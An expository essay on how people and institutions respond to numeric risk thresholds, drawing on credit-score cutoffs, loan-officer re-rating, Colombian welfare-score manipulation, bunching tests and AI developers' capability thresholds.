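# How numeric risk thresholds change the behaviour of those scored against them

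## Scores, thresholds and gates

A risk threshold is the value of a score at which an institution starts to treat a case differently. Banks, hospitals, chemical plants and AI companies all use them, and the people with something at stake often know what the thresholds are.

Suppose two people in the United States have the same income and debts, and each wants to buy a $300,000 house with a loan backed by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), the government agency that covers a lender's losses when a borrower defaults. One has a credit score of 580 and the other 579. The buyer at 580 needs a down payment of 3.5 percent, or $10,500 (Flanagan, *FHA loan pros and cons*). The buyer at 579 needs 10 percent, or $30,000. A one-point difference, on a scale where nearly everyone falls between 500 and 800, adds $19,500 to the down payment.

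The line dates from 2010, when the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), the FHA's parent, wanted fewer claims on its insurance fund. Under HUD's *Minimum Credit Scores and Loan-to-Value Ratios* (2010), borrowers who score 580 or above qualify for the largest loan the programme allows, those who score from 500 to 579 can borrow at most 90 percent of the home's value, and those below 500 are ineligible. Inman's *FHA raising FICO floor, reducing seller concessions* (2010) reports that the rate of serious delinquency over the previous five years was 29.8 percent among borrowers with a score under 580 and a down payment under 10 percent, against 9.29 percent for all FHA loans. HUD therefore had good reason to draw a line somewhere near 580, but the figures don't show that a borrower at 579 is much riskier than one at 580, because they compare a whole band of borrowers with all FHA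 loans.

The mortgage case has all the parts that matter in other fields. The *score* is a number or level that someone computes from inputs to represent a risk. The *threshold*, or cutoff, is the score at which the treatment of a case changes, here 580. A *gate* is a decision that depends on which side of a threshold the score falls, such as whether to approve a loan or release an AI model. The *scored party* is whoever gains or loses by the score, and there is often more than one. Here the scored parties include the buyer at 579, a loan officer who earns a commission when the loan closes, and the lender, which (as Flanagan warns) may set its own minimum above the FHA's.

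### Why institutions use cutoffs

A cutoff discards information. The FICO score, the credit score that American lenders use most, ranks borrowers by their probability of some credit trouble in the next two years, anything from one missed payment to bankruptcy. That probability falls gradually as the score rises, with no sudden drop at a cutoff such as 580. Some lenders adjust loan terms gradually to match.

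Thresholds remain in use because they are convenient. A clerk can apply one in seconds, which matters to an office with thousands of files. Two clerks with the same file reach the same answer, and a clerk who dislikes an applicant has less room to act on it. A supervisor can later check from the file whether the clerk followed the rule, which is much harder if the clerk was only told to use sound judgement.

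Cutoffs also let people who don't know each other do business. Bhide (2017) argued that this helped American lenders sell their mortgages to investors, a practice called securitization. The investor has never met the borrower and has good reason to distrust the lender's opinion of them, but the credit score comes from a credit bureau rather than the lender. On Bhide's account, securitization grew so large in the US partly because US rules pushed lenders towards such scores.

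His argument depends on one party making the score and another benefiting from it, which is not the case for many other scores.

### Four thresholds compared

| What the score stands for | Who supplies the inputs | Where the line lies | What crossing it brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score: a borrower's chance of missing payments | Banks and card companies, through credit bureaus | 580 for the FHA's smallest down payment | A down payment of 3.5 percent instead of 10 |
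| Transplant urgency status: a patient's risk of dying on the waiting list | The hospital that treats the patient | Medical criteria, such as the kind of heart support the patient is on | Earlier offers of a donor organ |
| Safety integrity level (SIL): how reliable a plant's safety function must be, in four bands, each ten times stricter than the last | Engineers who work for the plant's owner, or consultants it hires | Where the plant must cut the risk of an accident by a factor of 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 | Costlier equipment and more testing |
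| AI capability threshold: a level of dangerous ability in a model | The developer, sometimes with outside reviewers | Mostly a description in words | Stronger safeguards, and possibly a later release |

In the first two rows, borrowers and transplant patients want to cross the threshold, so the temptation is to push scores up. Plant owners and AI developers, in the last two rows, have a financial reason to stay below it, whatever their other motives, so the temptation there is to keep scores down.

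The transplant row is also unusual because patients move down the list when they become healthier. Moving up honestly means getting sicker, which nobody would choose, whereas a borrower can earn a better credit score by becoming a safer borrower.

The AI row fits the table least well, because AI thresholds often have no number. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, describes one threshold as the ability to give significant help with chemical or biological weapons to people who have only basic technical training. Another threshold, which is partly numeric, concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic would treat it as crossed if it saw or expected AI capabilities advancing at twice the rate of earlier progress made without much AI help, and if automation were plausibly a large part of the cause. It would also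 count as crossed if the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic itself decides whether either condition holds.

Outside review loosens that arrangement but does not end it. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR needed extensive private data from Anthropic to reach these conclusions.

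### How people respond to a line

Somebody records the facts of a case, somebody turns the record into a score, and a rule turns the score into a decision. Scored parties can try to influence any of these steps or change the case itself.

People who change the circumstances they are scored on may be doing what the institution hoped. A borrower who pays off a credit card owes less and is, other things equal, less likely to default. This is *real improvement*, in which the score improves because the risk falls. *Gaming* is any response that improves the score without changing the risk. The term covers lawful acts as well as fraud, and does not imply bad intent.

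Some gaming changes the facts of the case as well as the score. If the same borrower clears the card with a loan from a cousin, the credit bureau records less debt and the score rises, but the borrower owes as much as before, and nobody has lied. A hospital does something similar if it moves a patient onto a more intensive treatment that the patient does not need, because that treatment carries a higher urgency status. The patient actually receives the treatment and is exposed to its side effects.

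Other responses change only what is recorded about a case. A loan officer can enter slightly different income or expense figures until the software returns an approval. Hospital staff can alter a recorded birth weight so that it falls a few grams to one side of a cutoff. A single file is nearly useless as evidence of manipulation, because imprecise scales and typing mistakes can also move a case across a threshold.

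When a score comes from a forecast, the scored party may be able to change it without altering any facts. Engineers often use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to find the safety integrity level (SIL) a plant needs. LOPA multiplies accident frequencies by the failure probabilities of the plant's protections, and several of these figures are estimates. An engineer who picks the optimistic end of each range can get a SIL one level lower, and each choice may be defensible.

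A scored party can also change what counts as the thing being assessed. *Splitting* means dividing one thing into parts so that each falls below a threshold the whole would cross, as when a firm divides its stock of a hazardous chemical between two registered sites to keep each below a reporting limit. *Reclassification* means recording the same case under a different category. This often takes the case outside the rule without changing its score.

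Finally, the threshold itself can change. In November 2025 Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from American lenders, stopped requiring a minimum credit score of 620 for loans that go through its underwriting software, because the software would rely on its own wider analysis of risk, according to *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025). This doesn't look like gaming, since loans must still pass a risk assessment, though a differently calculated one. Rule changes deserve more suspicion when the scored party writes the rule, as AI developers do. In its first policy Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and in February 2026 the company substantially rewrote the policy. A company may do that because it has learned something or because it is getting close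 to the threshold, and outsiders will struggle to tell which.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two much-quoted laws predict trouble of this kind. Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, formulated one of them in *Problems of monetary management* (1975), a paper on British monetary policy. The British authorities had adopted a new approach to managing money in 1971, and it was not going well. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) quotes the law as "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." One early explanation, which McIntyre (2000) quotes from a reference book, was that financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset, so if the authorities control one type, business moves to another.

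Most people know the law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote this shorter version in 1997, when discussing the audit of British universities, and McIntyre notes that she was following Keith Hoskin. It makes a much stronger claim than Goodhart's original, which described only a tendency.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate social programmes, arrived at a similar law in the same decade. He wrote that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ..." and the more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor." His second claim, that the process itself is corrupted, goes beyond Goodhart. Campbell's examples included police forces whose superiors judged them by the share of crimes solved. Some officers failed to record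 complaints, which distorted the statistic. Some burglars got lighter sentences for confessing to extra burglaries, possibly including ones they had not committed, which distorted the statistic and also corrupted the administration of justice. Campbell took this evidence seriously but called it mostly anecdotal.

Neither law identifies who will respond, and it may not be the person being scored. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007) studied more than a million American home loans from 2001 to 2006, around a FICO score of 620, a cutoff that investors used when buying mortgages. Among loans with little paperwork on the borrower's income or assets, lenders securitized more than twice as many just above 620 as just below. The loans above the cutoff should have been slightly safer, but they defaulted more often within two years, by about one percentage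 point when the average default rate was about five percent. Keys and colleagues doubted that borrowers had manipulated their scores, because short of fraud it is hard to aim for a particular score, and improving one takes three to six months. They argued instead that lenders checked applicants less carefully when they expected to sell the loan. Other economists dispute that account of the cutoff, but if it is right, the score became less informative near 620 even though nobody had manipulated it.

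Officials who set a target often want to show that it has been met, according to *Goodhart's law* (2018), a note on the history of the idea. They too may change their behaviour to show this, or ignore manipulation when they notice it.

The laws also don't describe how people respond. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) argue in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that the name covers several distinct ways a metric can fail. The differences matter because a remedy for one response can be useless against another. An auditor who compares the file with the original documents will catch an invented income but will find nothing wrong with a treatment that the patient really received.

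The size of the effect can vary even within one market. Keys and colleagues found a similar threshold at 600 for loans with full paperwork. Lenders again securitized about twice as many loans just above it as just below it, but default rates on the two sides did not differ significantly. The likely reason is that full paperwork leaves less for a careful lender to discover, so less is lost when the lender stops looking. Goodhart's law alone would suggest the same collapse at both thresholds.

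To predict how much people will manipulate a score, Hennessy and Goodhart had to add the cost of manipulation, which the original law leaves out. In their model, a statistician publishes a scoring formula and each person shifts their inputs until a further shift would cost more than it gains. If the cost rises with the square of the shift, the best shift for any input is its weight in the formula divided by a number that measures how costly that input is to move. Doubling the weight therefore doubles the shift, and doubling the cost halves it. The model assumes that every extra point of score is worth the same, but this is false at a threshold. One more point is worth a lot to the buyer at 579 and nothing to a buyer at 700.

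## Why a cutoff invites a response, and how the response is detected

In a simple model of how a threshold changes behaviour, a party with true score s must reach a threshold T to pass. Passing is worth B, and each point of movement uses resources worth c. Getting from s to T therefore uses c(T − s), and the party moves if this is at most B, which means it starts no more than B/c points below the threshold.

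Suppose that reaching a score of 580 is worth $10,000 to a home buyer and that each extra point costs $500. (The benefit is less than the $19,500 difference in the FHA down payment because a buyer who puts less down has a larger loan to repay.) Then B/c is 20, and every buyer with a score from 560 to 579 raises it to 580. The buyer at 579 pays $500 for a gain of $10,000, while the buyer at 560 pays $10,000 and breaks even. A buyer at 559 doesn't raise their score, because reaching 580 would cost $10,500. Nobody goes past 580, since another point costs $500 and brings no further benefit.

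If the lender instead spreads the same $10,000 evenly over 100 points, the terms improve slightly with each point. A point is then worth $100 but still costs $500 to gain, so no buyer pays to raise their score. But if the lender spreads the $10,000 over only ten points, each is worth $1,000, and buyers within that range will pay to raise their scores to the top of it.

The cost c is that of the cheapest route to the cutoff, whether gaming or real improvement. If paying off debt costs $500 a point and hiding it with a loan from a cousin costs $50 a point, buyers with a willing cousin will hide it. They can also reach the cutoff from up to 200 points below it, instead of 20.

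### What the score is worth afterwards

Suppose there are ten buyers at every score and all the movement is gaming. The table compares recorded scores with and without the threshold.

| Recorded score | Buyers with no threshold | Buyers with a threshold at 580 | Their average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550–559 | 100 | 100 | 554.5 |
| 560–579 | 200 | 0 | – |
| 580 | 10 | 210 | 570 |
| 581–590 | 100 | 100 | 585.5 |

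Of the 210 buyers with a recorded score of 580, only ten have a true score of 580. The group's average true score is 570, so the lender should expect the group to default roughly as often as people at 570 used to. Buyers recorded at 581 still have a true score of 581. If the buyers who moved to 580 had done so by raising their true scores, the average true score there would be 580, and a recorded 580 would predict default as well as it did before.

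Real populations respond less than this, but a few movers are enough to make scores near the cutoff unreliable. If nine out of ten buyers between 560 and 579 do nothing, the 20 who move to 580 still outnumber the ten genuine cases there by two to one, and the average true score of the combined group is 573.

### Strategic classification

Studies have found that children from homes with many books do better at school, so a school could in theory select students by the number of books at home. Parents who heard of this could fill an attic with books that nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a game between two players, Jury and Contestant.

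Jury moves first and publishes a rule f that accepts or rejects each case. Contestant, who knows the rule, may then change a case x to Δ(x), at a cost that both players know. Jury's payoff is the probability that the rule's verdict on the changed case, f(Δ(x)), matches the correct label of the *original* case, h(x). Contestant's payoff is the verdict (+1 for acceptance, −1 for rejection) minus the cost of the change. Turning a rejection into an acceptance is therefore worth 2, and Contestant changes the case only when doing so costs less than 2. This is the home buyer's decision with B = 2, except that a Contestant who would just break even leaves the case unchanged.

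Because Jury commits to a rule first, it can allow for the moves it expects, for example by publishing a stricter line than the one it cares about. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient, nearly optimal method for finding a rule in cases like the books, where going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the extra books. They also proved that, for costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method guaranteed to stay fast as the problem grows. An easier goal is to find a rule that no small change would improve. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no method can always find such a rule quickly, unless two classes of problem that computer scientists believe to be different are the same.

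The definition doesn't account for real improvement. A weak student who becomes a strong one by studying in response to the rule keeps the original label, so accepting that student counts against Jury. The definition works well enough for people who buy books and don't read them, but poorly for a borrower who pays off debts.

### Performative prediction

A score can also change the risk it measures even if the scored party does nothing. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a prediction *performative* when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

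In ordinary machine learning, a developer looks for the model with the smallest average error on a fixed body of data. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model. Write D(θ) for the population that results once an institution makes its decisions with model θ. The *performative risk* of θ is its average error on that population:

PR(θ) = E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Strategic classification is the special case in which D(θ) changes because people alter their inputs.

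Institutions usually respond to changing data by retraining the model. The paper shows the effect of repeated retraining with a coin-tossing example, which can be adapted to loans using unrealistic numbers. Suppose that 70 percent of a risky group and 30 percent of a safe group would default if nobody scored them. Suppose also that each point of predicted risk above 50 percent raises the risky group's actual default rate by 0.2 points, and each point below 50 percent lowers the safe group's rate by the same amount. A model fitted to the old data predicts 70 percent for the risky group, but 74 percent default. After retraining, the model predicts 74 percent, and 74.8 percent default. With further retraining, the predicted and actual rates both settle at 75 percent.

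Perdomo and colleagues call a model like this *performatively stable*, meaning it is the best model for the data its own use produces, though it may not be the best model overall. If the bank predicted 83 percent for the risky group, about 77 percent would default. The prediction would be wrong, but its average squared error would be slightly smaller than at 75 percent, because lopsided outcomes are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey with the same main title, call reducing error by changing the outcomes *steering*, as opposed to learning. They compare stable models to echo chambers. A bank that checks its stable model against repayment records will find nothing to contradict it, even though the model helped to produce those records.

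Retraining is only sure to settle when small changes to the model have small effects on the population. Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme example of what can happen otherwise. The outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half, and 0 whenever it is above. If the model predicts 1, the outcome is 0, so the retrained model predicts 0. The outcome is then 1, and the cycle repeats for ever.

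### Looking for a bunch

Outsiders can't see true scores, but anyone with the records can count the recorded ones. In the table above, they would find 210 buyers at 580 and nobody in the 20 points below. *Bunching* means an excess of cases just on the favourable side of a threshold and a shortage just on the other side. To detect it, analysts need an assumption about how scores would be distributed without the threshold. They usually assume a smooth distribution, with about as many people at 579 as at 580.

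The standard test comes from *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (McCrary 2007; published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 2008). McCrary imagines a doctor who randomly assigns heart patients to two waiting rooms, planning to give a drug to everyone in room A and a placebo to everyone in room B. If the patients learn of the plan, room A will become crowded.

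The density test checks whether scores crowd near the threshold. The analyst first draws a histogram with very narrow bars, none of which straddles the threshold, then smooths the bars on each side separately, giving the most weight to those nearest the threshold. This gives two estimates of the distribution's height at the threshold, one from each side. The analyst then divides the difference between their logarithms by its standard error. A result above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to arise by chance.

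McCrary tried the test on two kinds of vote. In 16,917 elections to the US House of Representatives, where nobody can easily coordinate the voters, the distribution of the Democratic margin had no significant jump at zero (a log difference of −0.060, with a standard error of 0.108). In 35,052 votes by representatives within the House, the distribution had a large jump at 50 percent (a log difference of 0.521, with a standard error of 0.079), making it about 1.7 times as high just above the line as just below it. Proposals passed by one or two votes 2.6 times as often as they failed by that margin. Representatives can trade votes with each other, and theory suggests that the bills most likely to reach the floor are those that should narrowly pass. The test detected this sorting even though nobody had miscounted the votes, because it picks up honest and dishonest sorting alike.

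It also doesn't show how many cases moved or how far. Economists estimate both with a bunching estimator, a method that began in tax research and has since spread to fields such as education and regulation (Kleven 2016, *Bunching*). The version most useful here comes from Kleven and Waseem (2012), *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, published in 2013 as *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*. They studied income tax records from Pakistan, where each tax rate applied to a person's whole income. For the self-employed, the rate rose by 2.5 percentage points at 300,000 rupees, so earning one more rupee added about 7,500 rupees in tax. Economists call such a jump a *notch*. People with incomes just above a notch could work less and still take home more.

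The estimator works as follows.

1. Group taxpayers into narrow income bins (Kleven and Waseem used 100 rupees) and count the people in each.
2. Set aside the bins around the notch where the counts look distorted.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the remaining bins and continue it across the gap. The curve estimates what the counts would have been without the notch.
4. Below the notch, subtract the curve from the actual counts to get the *excess mass*. Above it, subtract the actual counts from the curve to get the *missing mass*.
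5. See how many people remain in the range where they would do better by earning less. If everyone responded it would be empty, so those who remain give the share who did not respond.

Self-employed taxpayers bunched below every notch, and more of them did so when the notch was larger. But 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed in the range where earning less would have left them with more money after tax stayed there, as did about 90 percent of wage earners. People who had filed tax returns before were less likely to make this mistake. So the simple model overstates how many people move, though the gap may narrow as people learn the rules.

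A 2008 reform let wage earners choose a second tax schedule, in which a higher rate applied only to the income above each line. Economists call this a *kink*, because the tax bill rises faster above the line but doesn't jump at it. For anyone who picked the cheaper schedule, the reform replaced each notch with kinks at other incomes. The bunches at the old notches disappeared, and Kleven and Waseem found no significant bunching at the new kinks, as one would expect from the $100-a-point example.

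Bunching that moves when the threshold moves is better evidence of a response than any single graph. Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment* describes a minimum tax on Pakistani firms. Most firms owed 35 percent of their profits or 0.5 percent of their turnover, whichever was more. A firm whose reported profit was 1.43 percent of turnover (0.5 divided by 35) saved nothing by reporting less. In 2006, 2007 and 2009, firms bunched at 1.43 percent. The bunching disappeared in 2008, when the minimum tax was not in force, and reappeared at 2.86 percent in 2010, after the government had doubled the turnover rate. The threshold was a very steep kink rather than a notch, since each extra rupee of reported profit added no tax below it and was taxed at 35 percent above it.

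The firms' case also helps to separate real changes from changes on paper. The minimum tax barely changed the reward for producing more, but it greatly changed the reward for hiding profits. If production alone explained the bunching, a 1 percent change in what firms kept from extra output would have changed their output by between 15 and 133 percent, which is absurd. Waseem concluded that most of the response was evasion. By contrast, Kleven and Waseem compared wage earners' taxable income with the wages that employers reported separately, and attributed about two-thirds of the response to people actually earning less.

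### Checking what happens later

Most scores come without a second record of that kind, but many can be checked against later outcomes. Buyers who reached 580 by gaming should default more often than buyers who were already there. In the worked example, they should default about as often as people whose true scores run from 560 to 579. Buyers who reached 580 by real improvement should default about as often as anyone else at that score. The lender can't tell which buyers moved, so it has to check whether buyers at 580 default more often than the trend among buyers at 585, 590 and so on would predict.

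This comparison is safer among buyers on the same side of the cutoff than between buyers on opposite sides, because the cutoff itself affects people. Buyers at 580 put less of their own money into the house than buyers at 579, and that alone could make them more likely to default.

A high default rate just above a cutoff also doesn't show who responded to the cutoff. At the credit score cutoff of 620, it may have been the lenders, as Keys and colleagues argued.

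People who move across a cutoff do not always turn out worse. McCrary simulated 50,000 workers and a training programme open only to people who earned less than a certain amount. Some workers just above the limit, those with the most to gain from the training, cut their hours to qualify. People just below the limit therefore benefited more from the training than people just above it would have. An evaluator who compared the two groups would overestimate the programme's benefit.

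### Bunching without gaming

Results can bunch at a cutoff because people make an honest effort to meet it, as marathon times show. *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, an analysis of nearly 9.8 million finishing times, found that they bunch at round numbers such as four hours. Runners plan for these times and adjust their effort near the finish, so someone who finishes in 3:59 really has run a marathon in under four hours. Explicit rewards don't explain the pattern, according to an earlier version of the paper.

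Retries are harder to classify. *Round Numbers as Goals* found that high-school students were more likely to retake the SAT, an American university admission test, when their score fell just short of a round number. Some may study before the retake. But test scores depend partly on luck, and if only those who fall short try again, some will reach the cutoff without having learned anything.

Rounding also produces bunches, and thresholds tend to be round numbers. Almost 60 percent of the self-employed taxpayers in Pakistan reported their income in round thousands, which Kleven and Waseem attribute to poor record keeping. There was a spike at 250,000 rupees, even though the tax rate did not change there. To avoid counting rounding as a response to tax, Kleven and Waseem used the spikes at ordinary round numbers to estimate how large a spike rounding alone would have produced at each notch.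 They also separately analysed the taxpayers who did not report round thousands, and still found sharp bunching.

People may also be missing from the records. If buyers who know the cutoff is 580 wait until they reach it before applying, the lender's files will contain few applicants at 575 even though nobody has altered anything. Some taxpayers facing a notch might stop working, which would leave missing mass above the line with no matching excess below it, though Kleven and Waseem thought their notches were too small for this. Marx (2018), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, found that standard methods overestimated bunching among charities, and recommended following the same organisations over time to see which disappear from the data.

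### When the counts cannot settle it

A smooth distribution doesn't prove that nobody interfered. McCrary gives the example of teachers who mark a test that decides which pupils must go to summer school. The teachers might fail some pupils who had just passed but would benefit from summer school, and pass an equal number who had just failed but would not benefit. These changes cancel out, so the density test finds nothing even though the teachers have changed many scores.

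The estimator depends on the shape that the distribution would have had in the stretch the bunchers came from. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (2021) points out that the data don't reveal this shape, so the analyst has to assume it. For kinks, *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (Huang, 2026) proved that a strong response combined with one underlying shape can produce exactly the same records as a weaker response combined with another, so more data of the same kind would not help.

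Huang showed that when very few people bunch, the usual estimate tends towards zero even though people do respond. If the sample contains no bunchers, the usual confidence interval shrinks to a single point, which makes the estimate look exact when the data hold almost no information.

McCrary's simulations show roughly how many cases the density test needs. With 50,000 observations, the standard error of the log difference was about 0.035, so the test could detect a jump of 7 or 8 percent at the threshold. With 1,000 observations, it was about 0.18, so the density would have to be over 40 percent higher on one side than on the other to be detected. A lender or a tax office has enough cases for the test. A chemical plant with a dozen safety functions, or an AI developer that has tested ten models, has too few for a useful histogram, so an outsider who suspects gaming has to examine how each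 score was produced.

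## Re-entering and adjusting inputs: credit and welfare scores

In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) used a European bank's records to study 242,011 consumer loan applications handled by 5,634 loan officers between May 2008 and June 2010. The bank did not let officers use their own judgement in lending decisions. An officer typed in the customer's details, and software returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). The rating used only *hard information*, meaning facts that can be entered on a form, such as income, debts and repayment history. If the rating was worse than the cutoff, the software rejected the application, and the officer could not overrule it.

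The officer could, however, change the details and ask for another rating. The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt, but a risk management system that the bank rarely used and most officers didn't know about archived them all. It held 442,255 attempts, an average of 1.83 per application and as many as 69 for one application.

Officers had good reason to try again. Their bonus, worth up to a quarter of their salary, depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether customers repaid. The average fee for a completed loan was about 20 times what an officer gained from a rating one notch better, so nearly all of the reward came from getting a loan past the cutoff. The bank later checked the paperwork for a random sample of loans, so an officer who invented figures ran some risk of being caught.

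### Trying again

Berg and colleagues give the example of a €4,000 loan from the afternoon of 4 May 2009, when an application needed a rating of 11 or better.

| Time | Monthly income | Debts | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03:24 | €1,900 | €23,000 | 12 | Software rejects |
| 4:14:28 | €1,950 | €23,000 | 12 | Software rejects |
| 4:15:00 | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Officer rejects |
| 4:15:31 | €1,950 | €19,000 | 12 | Software rejects |
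| 4:16:23 | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Loan granted |

The debt went from €10,000 to €19,000 and back in 83 seconds, which is not a typing error, though the first change to the debts might have been a correction.

The archive shows the same behaviour on a large scale. In 2008, when the cutoff was 14, applications first rated 14, which passed, averaged 2.09 attempts, while those first rated 15 averaged 3.23. In January 2009 the bank, worried about the European economy, tightened the cutoff to 11 but left the officers' lending targets unchanged. The jump in attempts moved to the new cutoff, with applications first rated 11 averaging 1.93 attempts and those first rated 12 averaging 2.76. In 2008, when a 12 still passed, applications first rated 12 had also averaged 1.93. Officers made fewer attempts than before on applications first rated 15, which were now four notches from passing instead of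 one.

Retries make a cutoff easier to pass even when each result is random. If each attempt has an independent 30 percent chance of passing, the chance of passing at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. An officer who adjusts the inputs can do better than random retries, because each new rating shows whether the last change helped.

Even so, of the roughly 35,000 applications that failed on the first attempt, only about 16 percent had passed by the last. Officers could edit a customer's income, costs, assets and debts, and the part of the rating based on these figures improved between the first attempt and the last. The credit bureau's score, which officers could not edit, hardly changed. Officers made slightly fewer attempts for existing customers, whose account history counted towards the rating, and more attempts for larger loans, which paid higher fees.

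### Correction or manipulation

An officer who sees a rejection may recheck the file and find a real mistake. If officers were correcting errors, the number of attempts should not predict default once the final rating is known. Berg and colleagues tested this by checking which loans defaulted. The table gives the percentage that defaulted within a year.

| Final rating | Period | One or two attempts | More than two attempts |
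|---|---|---|---|
| 14, the cutoff | 2008 | 7.1 | 12.1 |
| 11, not the cutoff | 2008 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| 11, the cutoff | 2009–10 | 7.8 | 10.1 |

The differences in the first and third rows are far too large to be due to chance, but the difference in the second row could be. The gap was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level at any rating away from the cutoff. If anything, the table understates the problem, because one retry can be enough to get an application through, and loans with one retry are counted under "one or two attempts".

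The details of the edits also fit manipulation. Loans defaulted more often when the attempts followed each other quickly, which suggests that the officer was trying out numbers rather than checking documents. Cuts to a customer's debts or costs went with more defaults, but additions to income or assets did not. An officer needs a document to add income but not to leave out a debt. The first rating also predicted default, and the improvement between the first and last ratings added nothing to the prediction, although it would have if the edits had reflected better information.

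McCrary's density test showed no jump in the *first* ratings at either cutoff, as we would expect if officers entered the facts honestly and changed them only after a rejection. The first ratings therefore gave Berg and colleagues something close to the true scores, which outsiders usually don't have.

Across all the bank's loans, the effect was moderate. For otherwise similar loans, going from one attempt to 2.63 (an increase of one standard deviation) raised the default rate by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, compared with an average rate of about 2.5 percent. The cost to the bank was still large. In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), the published version of the study, Berg and colleagues estimate that the officers' incentives lowered the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points, for example from 10 percent to 8.5 percent.

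The published version also reports that manipulation was widespread among officers, and that low performers manipulated more towards the end of the year, when they had little time left to increase the lending that determined their annual bonus. The 2013 version found that officers who had completed few loans in the previous three months made more attempts. That link disappeared when Berg and colleagues compared each officer's behaviour over time, so it probably reflects lasting differences between officers. Officers who had used the scoring system most in recent months had more loans default, even for a given number of attempts. Berg and colleagues suspect that these officers had learned from practice which change would work, and so needed fewer attempts.

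Every officer at this bank had the same kind of bonus, so the study cannot show how they would have behaved on a flat salary. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, analysed an experiment in which a bank paid only some of its officers by loan volume. These officers made 31 percent more loans, the loans were 15 percent larger, and the default rate rose by 24 percent, although the approved loans looked no different on paper.

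Loan officers may also believe the ratings they inflate. Cole, Kanz and Klapper had loan officers assess real applications under pay schemes the researchers assigned. Across 14,675 decisions, officers whose pay strongly rewarded approval gave ratings up to 0.3 standard deviations higher. The researchers took this as a sign that pay changes how risky a loan seems to the person assessing it.

### When officials receive the formula

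A loan officer can learn by trial and error what the software rewards, but officials in Colombia received the formula. In the 1990s the government began to ration subsidised health insurance using Sisben, a system that scored poverty from 0 (poorest) to 100. An urban family with a score of 47 or less qualified. Municipal staff went door to door with a questionnaire about housing, utilities, schooling and work, and the municipality entered the answers into software from the central government. Some time after July 1997, the central government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet.

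Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people interviewed between 1994 and 2003. They found no reliable break in the distribution of scores at the cutoff of 47 in the early years. From 1998, many more people scored just below the cutoff than just above it, and the gap grew over the following years.

Politicians were already using the system before then. Many residents believed that the interview alone would qualify them, and the number of interviews surged before mayoral elections, especially in 1997. Camacho and Conover call this use of the system strategic but not necessarily corrupt. The surges stopped after 1998, when the break at 47 appeared.

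To find out how the scores had changed, Camacho and Conover recalculated them from the recorded answers. The results mostly matched the recorded scores and had the same break at 47, so in most places someone must have altered the answers before the software calculated the scores. A few municipalities instead recorded whole-number scores that the formula could not produce. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They came from different neighbourhoods, but their forms all listed the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same score of 31. The forms also named the same supervisor, coordinator and data entry person.

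A density test at 47 would miss those 45,000 people because 31 is far below the line. Camacho and Conover found them by looking for families in the same municipality and month with nearly identical answers. They flagged about 415,000 people this way, and 97 percent of them were below the eligibility line. Only about half of respondents were below it in a 1993 national survey, conducted before anyone had a reason to manipulate the answers.

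Colombia's 1999 recession would not have produced a sharp break at exactly 47, though it could have made more people eligible. There was also no such break in household surveys from 1997 and 2003. The formula doesn't favour scores just below 47 either, and municipalities had not shifted their interviews to poorer neighbourhoods.

The election results are the best evidence of a motive. Camacho and Conover compared each municipality with itself at different elections. When the winning margin in the previous mayoral race was one standard deviation (about 18 percentage points) smaller, the break at 47 was 0.18 standard deviations larger in the six months before the next election. The effect was small, but they found none in the preceding six months or in the same months a year earlier. Mayors could not serve two terms in a row, though they could help their party or run for another post. The break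 also tended to be smaller in places with more community organisations or newspaper readers, but these links were even weaker.

Releasing the formula made manipulation easier, because an official could now work out which answers would bring a family below 47. But around the same time, residents were learning that they needed a low score, not just an interview, which gave politicians a new favour to offer. Camacho and Conover name both causes, and the date of the break doesn't show how much each contributed. The government evidently blamed the formula at least in part, since it kept the next one, introduced in 2003, secret.

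By their rough estimate, about three million people had their scores changed, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified. This cost about 7 percent of the health and social security budget. Many of those who gained may still have been poor. In the 1993 survey, people with a score of 47 had an income per head of about 15 percent of the minimum wage, compared with about 11 percent for people with scores from 0 to 25.

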